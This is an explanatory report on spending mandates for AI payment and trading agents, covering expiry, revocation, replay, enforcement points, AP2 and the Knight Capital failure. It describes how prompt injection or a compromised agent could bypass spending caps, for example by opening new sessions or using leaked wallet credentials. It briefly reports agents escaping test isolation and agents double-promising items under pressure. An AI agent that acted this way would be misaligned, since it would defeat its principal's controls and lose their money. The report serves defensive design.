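The wallet company MetaMask supports periodic allowances and streams. In MetaMask's *Use ERC-20 token permissions*, the example of a periodic allowance lets an application transfer 10 USDC (about $10) a day for a week, for a total of at most 70 USDC. The example of a stream makes 1 USDC available at the start and adds 0.1 USDC each second until it reaches a maximum of 2 USDC after ten seconds. A stream resembles a refilled allowance, but its maximum applies to the total released since the start, not to the unspent balance. If a stream releases $100 a day under a high maximum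 and the agent spends nothing for five days, it can then spend $500 at once. A refilled allowance with a maximum balance of $100 would have stopped growing after the first day.

MetaMask's allowances follow Ethereum's *ERC-7715*, a proposed standard for how applications ask wallets for permission to spend. Eco's *ERC-7715 Session Keys*, a vendor's guide, lists it as a draft. The draft defines an expiry rule, which makes a permission invalid at a stated time, and a command for revoking a permission early. But applications don't have to request an expiry time, and the draft's example wallet includes a type of token allowance that doesn't support one. The draft advises applications to request "a reasonable expiration time" but doesn't suggest a length. According to MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions*, AI agents can make these requests, and users can change the terms if the request allows it.

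British banks have a similar arrangement for software that moves customers' money between their own accounts. Under Open Banking's *Variable Recurring Payments* (2026), a customer sets a maximum per payment, a maximum per period and an optional expiry date. Periods can follow the calendar or start from the date of consent. If they follow the calendar, the bank reduces the first period's limit in proportion to the days left, so a customer who agrees to £300 a month on 21 June allows £100 for the rest of June. This prevents the software from moving £600 around the first reset, but it could still move £300 on 31 July and another £300 on 1 August.

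The payments company Yapily resets the periods for its payment limits at midnight UTC, even those that start from the date of consent, according to its *Information about VRP Mandates*. In summer, that is 1 a.m. in London. If someone agrees to a limit of £100 a day at 11 p.m. UTC, £200 could leave the account within two hours.

### What a short window gains and costs

A short window limits how long a thief can use a stolen mandate. If someone copies a mandate for $50 a day with 20 days left, they can take $1,000, but with one day left they can take only $50. A short window helps most when the theft happens some time after the principal issues the mandate. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from eBay, describes an attacker who finds valid mandates in debugging logs. A mandate that expired on Wednesday is worthless to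 an attacker who reads the log on Thursday. But a short window does little against prompt injection, because an agent that follows a hidden instruction may pay within seconds.

A short time window also leaves less time for the principal's wishes to change. If a client cancels the Tokyo meeting on Wednesday and the principal forgets to tell the agent, an agent whose mandate expired on Tuesday can't buy a useless ticket on Thursday.

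The most obvious drawback is that tasks can stop halfway. If an agent's mandate expires after it has bought an outbound flight but before it has bought the return from another airline, the principal may have to pay a higher fare later. An agent that is waiting for prices to fall may run out of time before they do. The principal can renew the mandate, but hourly renewals would be nearly as tiresome as approving every payment.

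A short window might also push an agent to accept a poor deal before its authority runs out. This is a conjecture, since no published study appears to test how an expiring mandate affects an agent's purchases. The closest experiments use other kinds of deadline, and their results differ.

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market with 100 agents and put a group of 20 under pressure for seven simulated days. Agents committed to 1,921 deals under pressure, compared with 1,457 under ordinary instructions. All five models tested also tried more often to promise one item to several buyers. These increases may be the feared effect of deadlines, but the instructions also added sales targets, so we can't tell which caused them.

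Agents can also fail to notice that time is running out. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer in four to six minutes. The agents had no clock, and each message used up time according to its length. When GPT-5.1 agents learned the time limit only at the start, they reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations. When every message also stated the time remaining, they reached a deal in 97 of 300. They could clearly negotiate, because they reached a deal at least 98 per cent of the time when the limit was a number of turns instead of minutes.

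Deals reached with a visible countdown had about the same combined value for the two sides as deals reached without one. This is mild evidence against the idea that time pressure makes agents accept bad terms, but only 12 deals had no countdown, and combined value could hide a worse result for one side.

*Can Large Language Models Execute Parent Orders?* (2026) tested language models on splitting a large trade into smaller ones. The models traded more while plenty of time remained, leaving less to sell near the deadline, whereas people tend to delay. An agent that does this would be under less pressure at the end, though it might buy or sell too early. Until someone tests actual mandates, a principal can reduce the risk by telling the agent how much time remains at each step and that it may finish without buying anything.

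### What outlasts the mandate

Expiry stops an agent from making new commitments, but it can't cancel existing ones. Suppose the Tokyo agent pays for a ticket by card at 5:55 p.m. on Friday. The issuer authorises the payment, and the airline submits the final amount on Monday, after the mandate has expired. The payment should still go through, because the airline has sold the seat. The enforcement point should therefore check the expiry time when it authorises the payment, and keep the money reserved until the final amount arrives. If the principal empties the prepaid account at 6 p.m., the airline's charge may fail or push the balance below zero. The account must also stay open for refunds.

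A subscription can continue long after the agent's mandate ends. If the agent signs up for a monthly fare tracker on Thursday and its mandate ends on Friday, the seller can keep charging under its own agreement with the customer. Unless the principal has restricted the agent to one-time payments, the software should list each subscription when the mandate ends, with its price and cancellation deadline.

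Another gap in wallet allowances is that the end time doesn't restrict tokens the agent has already taken. On Base, the spender uses a permission by transferring tokens from the owner's account to its own. The end time stops further transfers, but an agent could transfer its full allowance a minute before the end and spend it a month later. To prevent this, the principal would need to limit the agent's own wallet too, or have a separate program receive the tokens and pay the seller directly.

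For the trading agent, the main problem is what to do with its remaining shares. Suppose it holds $6,000 of shares when its month ends. One option is a forced sale, in which the broker or a simple program sells everything at expiry. The principal then has no further market risk, and nobody needs to be available to make a decision. But the shares sell for whatever buyers offer. If the mandate ends at 6 p.m. on a Friday, New York's exchanges have already closed their main session, so the order must wait until Monday or go to after-hours trading, where there are fewer buyers. Selling at 2 per cent below the last price would cost the principal $120.

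The other option is to hand the shares to a person, which avoids selling at a bad moment but leaves the money at risk. If the principal doesn't look at the account until Wednesday and prices have fallen by 5 per cent, the delay costs $300, though prices could equally have risen. The person also needs to know what the agent holds, why it bought it, and which orders are still open. An unfilled order to buy at a lower price can stay with the broker and go through weeks later, so the software should cancel such orders at expiry, whether it sells the shares or hands them over.

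When its mandate ends, the agent can reasonably hand over shares it has paid for in full. Short positions are much riskier to hand over because their potential losses are unlimited and can grow while the person is away. The agent should close them before the mandate ends unless someone has already agreed to take them on.

A principal can combine the two options by ending the authority to buy a few days before the authority to sell. In those last days, the agent could only reduce its positions, and it could do so during normal trading hours. Anything left at the end would go to a named person. Separate expiry times also keep the agent from having to sell its shares after it has lost permission to place orders, which can happen with a single expiry time.

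### Revocation

A principal can revoke the mandate before it expires. On Base, either the account's owner or the spender can revoke it, and the revocation is permanent. Under the Open Banking standard, a bank must reject any payment that arrives after the customer has withdrawn consent at the bank.

Revocation works only if it reaches the enforcement point. A merchant that checks a mandate's signature and expiry date but not a list of revoked mandates will keep accepting a revoked one until it expires. A short window is a useful backup because it limits how long a mandate stays usable after a failed revocation. On a blockchain, revocation is a transaction, and a dishonest spender may be able to take the money before the network processes the revocation.

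It is also fairly safe for a principal to delegate the power to revoke. MetaMask has a permission that lets an application cancel a user's existing token allowances, regularly or during an attack. An agent with only this permission could interrupt legitimate payments, but it couldn't spend anything.

### Replay

A replay is the reuse of an authorisation. If a mandate for one $1,640 ticket stays valid for an hour and the payment service checks only its signature and expiry time, anyone who holds a copy can present it repeatedly during that hour. An honest agent can cause the same problem by resending a payment when it doesn't receive a reply.

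Lan and colleagues propose giving each mandate a random number, or nonce, that the payment service will accept only once. The service looks up and records the nonce in one indivisible operation, as with a budget reservation. It also checks that the task, agent, merchant and scope match the mandate, so that no one can use an unspent mandate with a different merchant.

This system blocked every simulated attack, while a program that checked only signatures and expiry times blocked none. That result was predictable, because stopping the attacks required exactly the checks that the simpler program lacked. It is more useful to know that checking each request took about 3.8 milliseconds on average at 10,000 requests a second.

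Short windows reduce the storage needed for replay protection, because the service can delete a nonce once its mandate has expired. At 10,000 payments a second, a service has to store 3 million nonces if mandates last five minutes, but about 26 billion if they last 30 days.

These tests used an early version of AP2. According to *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), Google released version 0.2 in April 2026 with defences against replay. The protocol distinguishes an open mandate, which sets limits in advance, from a closed mandate, which authorises one checkout. The paper's security requirements allow each closed mandate to be used only once, and an open mandate to support several payments only if its recurrence and budget limits permit them.

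An agent could still pay twice by creating two closed mandates for the same purchase. AP2's *Flow Examples* therefore tells the agent not to create an overlapping mandate until it receives a receipt showing that the earlier attempt failed. But a compromised agent could ignore this rule, so the payment service also needs to count each attempt against the budget.

### The delay between checking and paying

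A correct check can be out of date by the time the money moves. The Tokyo agent might decide to buy at a fare of $1,640, but the page could change to $1,890 before its click takes effect. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies it in agents that use web browsers. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers found this weakness in ten open-source browser agents and on many real websites.

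In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built 66 tasks to study the same problem in agents that use other tools. They tried rewriting the user's prompt, monitoring for changes after a check, and combining the check and the action into one tool. Together, these measures reduced the share of runs containing the weakness from 12 to 8 per cent.

Payments allow a stricter solution because the enforcement point can check the final request. If the agent's authorisation names the payee and the exact amount, a charge of $1,890 fails against an approval for $1,640, even though both are below the $2,000 ceiling. The enforcement point should also check the expiry time, any revocation and the remaining budget in the same operation that commits the payment. A blockchain program can do this in a single transaction. When a payment passes through a wallet company, a card network and a bank, each with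 its own clock and records, these conditions can change after an early check, so the check has to happen at the last point that can still refuse the payment.

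## Where limits are enforced, and how enforcement fails

A mandate can't stop a payment by itself. It needs an enforcement point, such as a card's issuer, that can refuse a payment. An enforcement point has to meet three requirements:

- Every transaction that the limit covers passes through it.
- The agent can't alter it or the limit it applies.
- It holds the information that the limit depends on, such as how much the agent has already spent.

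A spending limit can fail if the agent can bypass it, if the agent can change it, or if the program enforcing it doesn't know how much has already been spent. An agent could get around a card limit by ordering a bank transfer, or around a check in its own code by editing it. A $200 daily limit can allow $1,000 a day if the program that applies it restarts four times and counts from zero each time.

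### Five places to enforce a limit

The table compares five possible enforcement points.

| Enforcement point | What passes through it | How an agent might alter the limit | What it knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own code | Only the payments that the agent makes through that code | By editing the code or its settings | The task, the basket and the agent's own record of spending |
| A wallet or payment-session service | Every payment that needs the service's approval | By using an administrator's permissions, if it has them | The amount, the recipient and spending through the service |
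| A card issuer | Nearly every charge to that card | By logging in to the cardholder's account, if it can | The merchant, the total and earlier charges, but rarely the items |
| A blockchain contract | Every transfer that uses the permission it controls | By using the owner's key, if it has it | The token, the amount, the time and the receiving address |
| A broker | Every order in that brokerage account | By logging in as the customer, if it can | The account's cash, holdings and open orders |

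The agent's own code has access to the most information about the task, but limits enforced there are the easiest to get around. The code also may not limit spending at all. In August 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published an open-source harness, the software that turns a model into an agent. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that its only overall limit was a cap on the number of rounds, and that its documentation listed price budgets as future work. A check in the agent's code can still catch honest mistakes, because it can compare a whole basket with the request before anything reaches the bank.

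A blockchain contract is the hardest of the five to get an exception from, because it has no staff and applies its code to every request. For the same reason, nobody can correct a faulty limit unless the programmer built in a way to change it, and anyone who gains control of that mechanism can change the limit too. The contract also can't check what the money buys.

A broker has the best information about a trading agent's risk. It can reject an order that the account can't pay for, and it knows whether a sale closes a position or opens a short one. But its checks mainly protect the broker from customers who can't pay their debts. It may not offer a limit that the principal wants, such as holding at most $3,000 of any one stock. Another program would then have to check each order before passing it to the broker.

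If an agent can pay in several ways, its spending limits are enforced in several places, which don't normally share their totals. With a $500 limit on a card and another $500 in a wallet, the agent can spend $1,000. A principal who wants a $500 limit overall must either split the $500 between the card and the wallet or send all payments through one component that tracks the total.

### Payment sessions in AgentCore

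Amazon Web Services (AWS) released AgentCore payments for general use in August 2026. It lets agents buy small online services, such as a web page or a database query, often for a few cents. AWS's *Create a payment session* describes a session with an expiry time and an optional spending limit. Its sample code opens a 60-minute session with a $100 budget.

A payment takes four steps:

1. The agent asks a website for something, and the website replies with a price.
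2. The agent sends the price to AgentCore, along with identifiers for the session and the wallet.
3. AgentCore checks whether the payment would take the session over its budget. If so, it refuses.
4. If the payment fits, AgentCore has it signed and returns a cryptographic proof, which the agent passes to the website.

According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available*, AgentCore runs a deterministic budget check before a payment is signed. If signing fails after AgentCore has deducted the amount, the service adds it back to the budget.

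The money comes from a stablecoin wallet at Coinbase or Privy, a wallet company owned by the payments firm Stripe. The user funds the wallet on the provider's pages and separately gives the agent permission to spend from it. The agent never receives the user's card number or the developer's credentials for the wallet provider.

AWS's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* claims that prompt injection can't lift a session's spending cap, because AgentCore enforces it outside the model. That is true only if the agent can't open sessions. Otherwise, an agent that had used up its $100 budget could open a new session with a $10,000 budget, which AgentCore would then enforce.

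AWS's *IAM roles for AgentCore payments* describes one role that can create sessions and wallets but is explicitly barred from making payments, and another that can make payments and read the remaining budget but can't create a session. AWS tells developers never to let one role both create sessions and make payments. Developers also have to make sure that the agent can't switch from one role to the other.

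AWS also suggests letting an AI coding assistant set all of this up, including the session and the agent's payment tool. This is convenient, but it means the assistant helps set the limits. A person should check the budget and permissions it writes, and the assistant shouldn't keep its access once the paying agent is running.

Even with the roles set up correctly, a session covers only part of a mandate. Its cap applies to that session alone, so a program that opens ten $100 sessions has authorised $1,000. A session created without the optional budget has only a time limit. Sessions also don't restrict who receives the money. AWS recommends a separate policy engine for that. The engine decides which paid tools an agent may call and with what inputs. Without it, a developer who sets a budget has a budget ceiling and a time window but hardly any scope limit.

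Payments could also bypass AgentCore. The service uses the developer's credentials to request signatures from Coinbase or Privy. If someone leaves a copy of those credentials in the agent's files, the agent might request signatures directly from the wallet provider, without AgentCore checking the payment. Only the wallet's balance and the limits in the user's own grant would then constrain the agent's spending.

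### Policy rules at Fireblocks

Fireblocks, which provides digital-asset wallets to companies, offers an agent for the same kind of small payment. According to its documentation, "The agent enforces no spending limit of its own." The agent's code has no cap on single payments or daily spending. The agent also has no private key, so it must ask Fireblocks to sign each payment, and Fireblocks applies the customer's rules before signing.

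These policy rules can cap each payment and total spending per hour or day, restrict recipients and assets, and require a person's approval above a chosen amount. Fireblocks says these limits hold even if an attacker takes over the computer running the agent. That is believable for a cap on amounts, because the attacker would control the requests but not the key. The attacker could still request any payment the rules allow.

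Without such rules, the agent checks that its vault, the account it draws on, has enough money for a payment, but not whether the price is reasonable. If the vault holds $500 and a data service that normally charges one cent asks for $400, the agent requests a signature. Fireblocks suggests a cap of about a dollar per payment for services like this, which would block the $400 charge.

The agent's balance also limits how much it can lose between refills. Fireblocks calls the balance a hard ceiling on what the agent can ever spend, but it also advises companies to keep the balance small and top it up on a schedule. If a company refills a vault to $200 every Monday, an agent that empties it each week will spend $800 in four weeks, so the company has to limit the refills as well.

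Fireblocks recommends that two people approve any change to the policy rules. Even though the agent has no key, an employee could raise a limit by mistake or because a message from the agent persuaded them to, and requiring a second approver protects against this. Fireblocks also suggests a separate vault for each agent, so that one compromised agent can't spend another's money.

For services with variable prices, AWS supports payments in which the agent authorises a maximum and the seller charges for actual use at the end. Fireblocks prefers payments of an exact amount when the web address or the text that the model reads can't be trusted. A dishonest seller could claim the whole maximum every time, so the budget check should reserve all of it. Both companies are describing their own products, so their descriptions don't replace an independent test.

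### How AP2 checks a mandate

AgentCore and Fireblocks each control the step where a payment gets its signature. Google's Agent Payments Protocol instead spreads the checks across several organisations that may have no contract with one another. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* assigns the work to five roles:

- The shopping agent finds the goods, assembles the basket and makes the purchase.
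- The trusted surface is the screen on which the user reads and approves a mandate. It must not contain a language model.
- The credential provider supplies the means of payment, such as a token for a card.
- The merchant sells the goods and confirms the basket and price.
- The merchant's payment processor takes the payment.

AP2 has two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and a payment mandate covers how it pays. Each can be open, setting limits in advance, or closed, authorising one checkout. When the user isn't present, a purchase works like this:

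1. The shopping agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. In the specification's sample, the payment mandate allows up to $200 at one shop and expires after an hour.
2. The trusted surface shows the drafts to the user, confirms who the user is, for instance with a fingerprint, and signs them. The open mandates include the agent's public key, so another program can't use them without the matching private key.
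3. The user leaves. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a checkout document with its contents and price.
4. The agent writes a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for this basket, and signs both with its own key. In the sample, the payment is for $199. Both contain a hash of the merchant's document, a short code computed from its contents, so neither mandate will match a different basket.
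5. The credential provider receives the open and closed payment mandates. It checks the signatures, confirms that the payment meets the user's limits, and issues a payment token. A card network may check them too.
6. The merchant receives the token and the checkout mandates. It checks that the basket is the one it signed and meets the user's limits on what to buy.
7. The payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the payment. The merchant and the processor then issue signed receipts.

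Open mandates are unnecessary when the user is present, because the user sees the finished basket and the trusted surface signs the closed mandates directly. A merchant or credential provider can also escalate an unattended purchase by returning an error that brings the user back to approve it.

The signature in step 2 can come from the user's key or from that of the company that provides the agent. If the company signs, everyone else in the chain has to trust that it showed the user the right mandate and obtained consent.

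AP2 requires every check to run in deterministic code, even at a merchant that uses a language model to talk to customers. It treats the shopping agent as a possible attacker. The agent signs the closed mandates, but its signature counts only if the user's open mandates permit the purchase. AP2 describes the main limits on a payment mandate as follows.

| Limit | What the verifier checks | Does it need a record of earlier payments? |
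|---|---|---|
| Payee | The merchant is on the permitted list | No |
| Amount | The payment is within the permitted range and in the right currency | No |
| Execution date | The payment falls between the earliest and latest permitted dates | No |
| Recurrence | Enough time has passed since the last payment, and the number of payments is within the maximum | Yes |
| Budget | This payment plus all earlier ones comes to no more than the maximum | Yes |

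Any verifier with the two payment mandates can check the payee, amount and date. Checking recurrence and budget also requires information about what the agent has done elsewhere.

### Who keeps the running total

If an open payment mandate has a $1,000 budget and allows repeated purchases, an agent could spend $600 at one merchant and then try to spend $600 at another. Neither merchant can tell from its own sale that the total would reach $1,200, so someone who sees both payments has to add them up.

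AP2 requires that addition but doesn't name anyone to do it. Its budget rule requires a verifier to count earlier payments and add each newly approved amount to the total. Elsewhere, AP2 assigns the job of checking a payment mandate's limits to the credential provider and, where one is involved, the card network. By implication, then, the credential provider must keep the total. This is sensible because the agent must get a token from the credential provider before every purchase, whichever merchant it buys from. In this example, the provider would approve the first $600 payment and refuse the second.

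The arrangement fails when one mandate covers several means of payment. AP2's example of a list of permitted payment instruments contains a card and an account on UPI, India's instant-payment system. If different companies provide the two, an agent with a $1,000 budget can spend $600 through each. Each company calculates a total of $600 and approves the payment, so the user spends $1,200. A card network might not detect the overspending, because it handles only the card payment.

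Aviv and colleagues make verifiers in general responsible for keeping a reused open mandate within its limits, so the same gap remains when there are two verifiers. AP2's rule that the agent must wait for a rejection before presenting another open mandate doesn't close the gap, because a compromised agent could ignore it. Read literally, the rule would also forbid the repeated purchases that the recurrence limit permits.

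Until the protocol specifies who tracks the total, it is safest to allow only one payment instrument in any mandate that has a budget, so that one credential provider sees every payment. A user who wants both the card and the UPI account could sign two mandates for $500 each, but neither would cover a $600 purchase.

The specification is also ambiguous about the units of its limits. It defines the amount limit in cents, and its sample mandate writes $200 as 20000. But a shorter example next to the definition has a maximum of 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. The budget limit's definition doesn't mention a unit, and its example is 1000.00. A verifier that treated 20000 as dollars would allow payments up to a hundred times the intended limit.

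The recurrence rule has a smaller problem of the same kind. It requires the maximum number of payments to be at least "the current occurrences". On a mandate for 12 monthly payments, a verifier that counts only earlier payments will allow 13, while one that also counts the present payment will allow 12, so two companies could each follow the text carefully and enforce different limits.

One company may also play several or all of the five roles. This isn't necessarily unsafe, but a merchant, a bank and a card network that check a purchase separately can catch one another's mistakes, while a single company running all the checks on shared software might repeat the same mistake at every step. Nobody can yet say how real operators handle this, because Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2 to examine and had to build their own. The attacks they tried on it are described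 later.

Mastercard worked with Google on a related system, Verifiable Intent, which is designed to work with AP2. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes it as a tamper-resistant record that connects the cardholder's identity, their instructions and the resulting purchase, and shows each party only the details it needs. Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, presents it as proof of authorisation and as evidence for disputes. A merchant can also use it to decide whether to ask for further confirmation before completing a sale. But a record that the user authorised $200 doesn't stop a $300 charge unless the merchant or the card's issuer compares the two and refuses the charge.

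### Knight Capital and the market access rule

The same problem arose in securities markets well before anyone connected a language model to a brokerage account. Trading programs can send orders faster than people can read them, and a broker with direct access to an exchange can pass a program's mistakes straight into the market. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule.

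The rule requires brokers with direct market access to maintain controls against erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset limits on total credit and capital, according to Mondaq, a legal news service. With limited exceptions, the broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, so a customer can't have its own trading program enforce the limits on that program.

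Knight Capital, a large American broker, had been subject to the rule for about a year when its order router failed on 1 August 2012. The router split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to the market. Feldman's case brief, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, explains that a technician updating the router's software missed one server, and nobody checked. The old code on that server had once counted completed child orders and stopped when they filled the parent order, but Knight had since moved that feature and never retested the code. The server therefore kept sending child orders after the parent orders were filled.

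According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the router sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes while handling 212 small customer orders. This led to more than 4 million trades, for over 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million. Knight later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

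Knight had assigned a $2 million limit to the account that received the unwanted trades, according to the SEC, but hadn't connected that account to any automated control on the firm's total exposure. Its positions grew to more than 3,000 times the limit, and no orders were blocked. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them.

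According to Advisor.ca, a Canadian financial news site, the SEC also found that Knight had no adequate control at the last point before orders reached the market. A control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it could have detected that 212 orders had become millions. The SEC faulted Knight's financial controls too, because they couldn't stop orders that took the firm as a whole past its capital limits.

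That comparison would suit a payment agent too. A separate program could check each payment leaving the account against the purchases the enforcement point has approved, and freeze the account if a payment has no match. This wouldn't depend on finding out why the agent had gone wrong, just as a check at Knight wouldn't have depended on finding out about the missing software.

The market access rule gives less protection to the principal with a $10,000 trading agent. It requires the broker to set limits, but the broker chooses them with its own risks in mind. An agent could lose the whole $10,000 on legitimate orders well within those limits. Knight's router ran fixed code, so engineers could explain every order once they had found the fault. An LLM agent's mistakes may be harder to reproduce, which makes a dependable check outside the agent more valuable.

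### Limits that nothing enforces

Knight had a recorded limit of $2 million, but no program applied it. Even people who work on enforcement can easily make this mistake. Bhardwaj and colleagues built a system meant to guarantee that agents stop on time, stay within budget and finish their work. When they checked their own paper and software, they found six limits that they had written down but never enforced, including an assumption in one of their mathematical propositions.

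The system runs software tasks and doesn't make payments, and the researchers examined only their own work, so the count doesn't estimate how common the fault is elsewhere. But they had good reason to get this right and still missed the fault six times. A developer adding a spending limit to an ordinary product probably has less time to check for it.

One way to test a limit is to ask what would fail if somebody deleted the code that enforces it. If every check would still pass without that code, either no check covers it or it does nothing. You can't tell this from the settings page, which shows the same limit whether or not it is enforced.

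To test a $2,000 payment ceiling, a developer could use a copy of the system with play money and request a payment of $2,001, first with the check in place and then without it. The payment should fail the first time and succeed the second. If it succeeds both times, the check isn't enforcing the ceiling. If it fails both times, something else is blocking it, perhaps a low balance, and the developer still doesn't know whether the ceiling works.

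A principal can't delete code at a card issuer, but can run a similar test by changing the card's limit. A $6 purchase should fail when the limit is $5 and go through when it is $10. The test costs a few dollars and should be repeated after the issuer or the developer changes the software, since Knight's counting feature had worked until someone moved it. The isolation around an agent also needs testing, because OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that agents in supposedly isolated tests had reached real organisations' systems.

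A limit can also fail when the enforcement point runs but relies on the wrong information. A later audit of Bhardwaj and colleagues' software found three checks that relied on information from the thing they were supposed to check. For example, one record of which check had run was copied from the check's own report. AI agents that hadn't written the code carried out the audit. The three faults were in parts of the software that shared no code.

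A spending ceiling can fail if the payment system reads the amount from the agent's description of a purchase. An agent could write "seat fee, $40" and submit a transaction for $400, and the check would compare $40 with the ceiling. A stricter ceiling wouldn't help much. The enforcement point has to read the amount and payee from the transaction it is about to sign or authorise, because that transaction moves the money.

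The enforcement point needs a rule for when it can't reach a decision. Bhardwaj and colleagues give their checks three possible results: pass, reject, or unable to judge. A check can return "unable to judge" only when it has been called incorrectly or its own files are missing. If the agent's work is empty or unreadable, the check must reject it, so that an agent can't avoid being judged by submitting nothing.

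The same division works for payments. If a basket arrives without item descriptions, the enforcement point should refuse the purchase and report to the agent what is missing. If the list of permitted payees has disappeared from the enforcement point's own database, the agent can't fix the problem by changing the basket. The enforcement point should still refuse the payment, but alert the operator instead of leaving the agent to keep trying.

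## Choosing limits for a given task

Even with a reliable enforcement point, the principal has to choose the limits. A ceiling set too high lets a deceived or faulty agent lose more money, while one set too low blocks legitimate purchases, which then either fail or take up a person's time.

### Sizing one ceiling

Suppose a company is choosing between a $40 and a $90 ceiling for each task it gives a purchasing agent. 10 per cent of tasks need more than $40, and 1 per cent need more than $90. When a task needs more than the ceiling, the agent asks an employee, whose time costs $5 per request. When an attack or a fault leads to misuse, the company loses the whole ceiling. The expected cost per task is:

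chance of misuse × ceiling + share of tasks over the ceiling × $5

| Chance of misuse per task | $40 ceiling | $90 ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | $0.40 + $0.50 = $0.90 | $0.90 + $0.05 = $0.95 |
| 0.1 per cent | $0.04 + $0.50 = $0.54 | $0.09 + $0.05 = $0.14 |

At a 1 per cent chance of misuse, the $40 ceiling is slightly better. At 0.1 per cent, the $90 ceiling costs about a quarter as much as the $40 one. They break even at 0.9 per cent, where the higher ceiling adds $0.45 to the expected loss by putting an extra $50 at risk, and saves $0.45 of employees' time.

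The same reasoning works for any ceiling. Raising the ceiling by a dollar increases the expected loss by a dollar times the chance of misuse, and saves $5 times the share of tasks whose cost falls within that dollar. If the chance of misuse is 1 per cent and expensive tasks are rarer than cheap ones, the company should keep raising the ceiling until fewer than one task in 500 has a cost within the next dollar.

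The example assumes that misuse is equally likely under both ceilings, although a $90 ceiling might attract more attackers. It also assumes that the employee always answers correctly and that waiting costs nothing. If fares rise while the agent waits, so that each request costs $20 in total, then at a 1 per cent chance of misuse the $40 ceiling costs $2.40 per task and the $90 ceiling costs $1.10. The break-even chance of misuse rises to 3.6 per cent.

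The chance of misuse is the hardest number to find, because published tests mostly measure how often attacks succeed, not how often working agents encounter them. Without Suresh and Gao's controls, about a third of the test attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded. If agents encountered such an attack in one task in 50, the chance of misuse would be about 0.7 per cent and the $90 ceiling would be better. At one task in 20, the chance would be about 1.7 per cent and the $40 ceiling would be better. A rough guess is often enough, since the two ceilings cost nearly the same close to the break-even point.

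Expected cost is a poor guide to setting a limit when one loss would be ruinous. A company can absorb an occasional $90 loss, but losing $10,000 may be more than a family can bear, however unlikely it is. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a proposal from researchers at Microsoft, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, who argue that people will give agents only low-risk tasks unless their losses are capped. Under the proposal, an agent's provider would post collateral before using a customer's money, and an underwriter could promise to repay losses in return for a premium. The premium would have to cover the expected losses, so insurance wouldn't make a high ceiling cheaper on average, but it could make the worst case bearable. The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet has accurate models for pricing this risk.

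### Exposure across many mandates

A principal's total exposure is the ceiling multiplied by the number of mandates that are live or renewed during a period. A company that runs 400 research tasks a day, each with a $5 mandate, risks $2,000 a day, or $60,000 over 30 days. If each mandate lasts a week and nobody closes it when the task ends, 2,800 mandates can be live at once, with up to $14,000 left to spend.

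The average loss understates this exposure. If each task has a 0.1 per cent chance of misuse, the company loses an average of $2 a day across 400 tasks. But the tasks probably share a model, a prompt and several data suppliers, so one poisoned page or faulty update could affect them all on the same day. The company therefore also needs a ceiling on their combined spending.

This shared ceiling can be much tighter relative to normal spending, because cheap tasks offset expensive ones. Suppose a task costs $1 on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much costs vary) of $1. If the costs are independent, 400 tasks a day cost $400 on average, with a standard deviation of $20, which is $1 times the square root of 400. A shared ceiling of $500 is five standard deviations above the average and cuts the daily exposure by three-quarters. But if a supplier doubled its prices, every task's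 cost would rise together, so someone must be available to raise the ceiling.

### A mandate for the Tokyo booking

The table turns "book a flight to Tokyo under $2,000 this week" into a complete mandate.

| Field | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Principal and agent | The traveller and one booking agent, which may not delegate | One agent can do the whole task, so nobody has to divide the budget |
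| Budget ceiling | $2,000, including fees and later charges | The principal chose this figure, and it should cover everything they will owe |
| Payment limits | At most three payments, with no separate cap on each | The ticket may use nearly the whole budget, and a bag and a seat may cost extra |
| Action | One-time payments | This blocks subscriptions and paid memberships |
| Payee | Four named airlines | A hidden instruction on a web page can't add a payee |
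| Goods | One return ticket to Tokyo in the principal's name, on stated dates, plus a bag and a seat | A limit to airlines alone would allow a ticket for someone else |
| Instrument, asset and account | A virtual card, in US dollars, on a prepaid account that holds $2,000 and receives any refund | The agent can't reach the principal's other money |
| Purpose | The principal's trip; a model may reject a payment but can't override another limit | A fooled model can't widen the mandate |
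| Time window | From signing until Friday at 6 p.m., New York time | The principal needs the ticket this week, and software needs an exact time |
| Escalation | Fares over $2,000, other airlines and travel insurance | Each depends on a preference that the request doesn't state |
| Enforcement point | The card issuer checks the payment, and separate software checks the airline's signed basket | The issuer rarely sees what a payment buys |
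| At expiry | The issuer blocks new payments but keeps money reserved for charges still to come | The airline may submit its final charge on Monday |

The sizing formula is less useful here because the principal is buying one ticket and has no record of similar tasks. They can instead compare the $2,000 they might lose with the trouble of answering a message about a $2,040 fare. If they can easily reply during the week, they could set the ceiling at $1,700 and let the agent ask for more.

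### A mandate for metered data

The next mandate is for the company with 400 research tasks a day. Its agents buy database queries that normally cost one cent each.

| Field | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Principal and agent | The company and one agent per task, each with its own mandate | An agent stuck in a loop can't use up another task's allowance |
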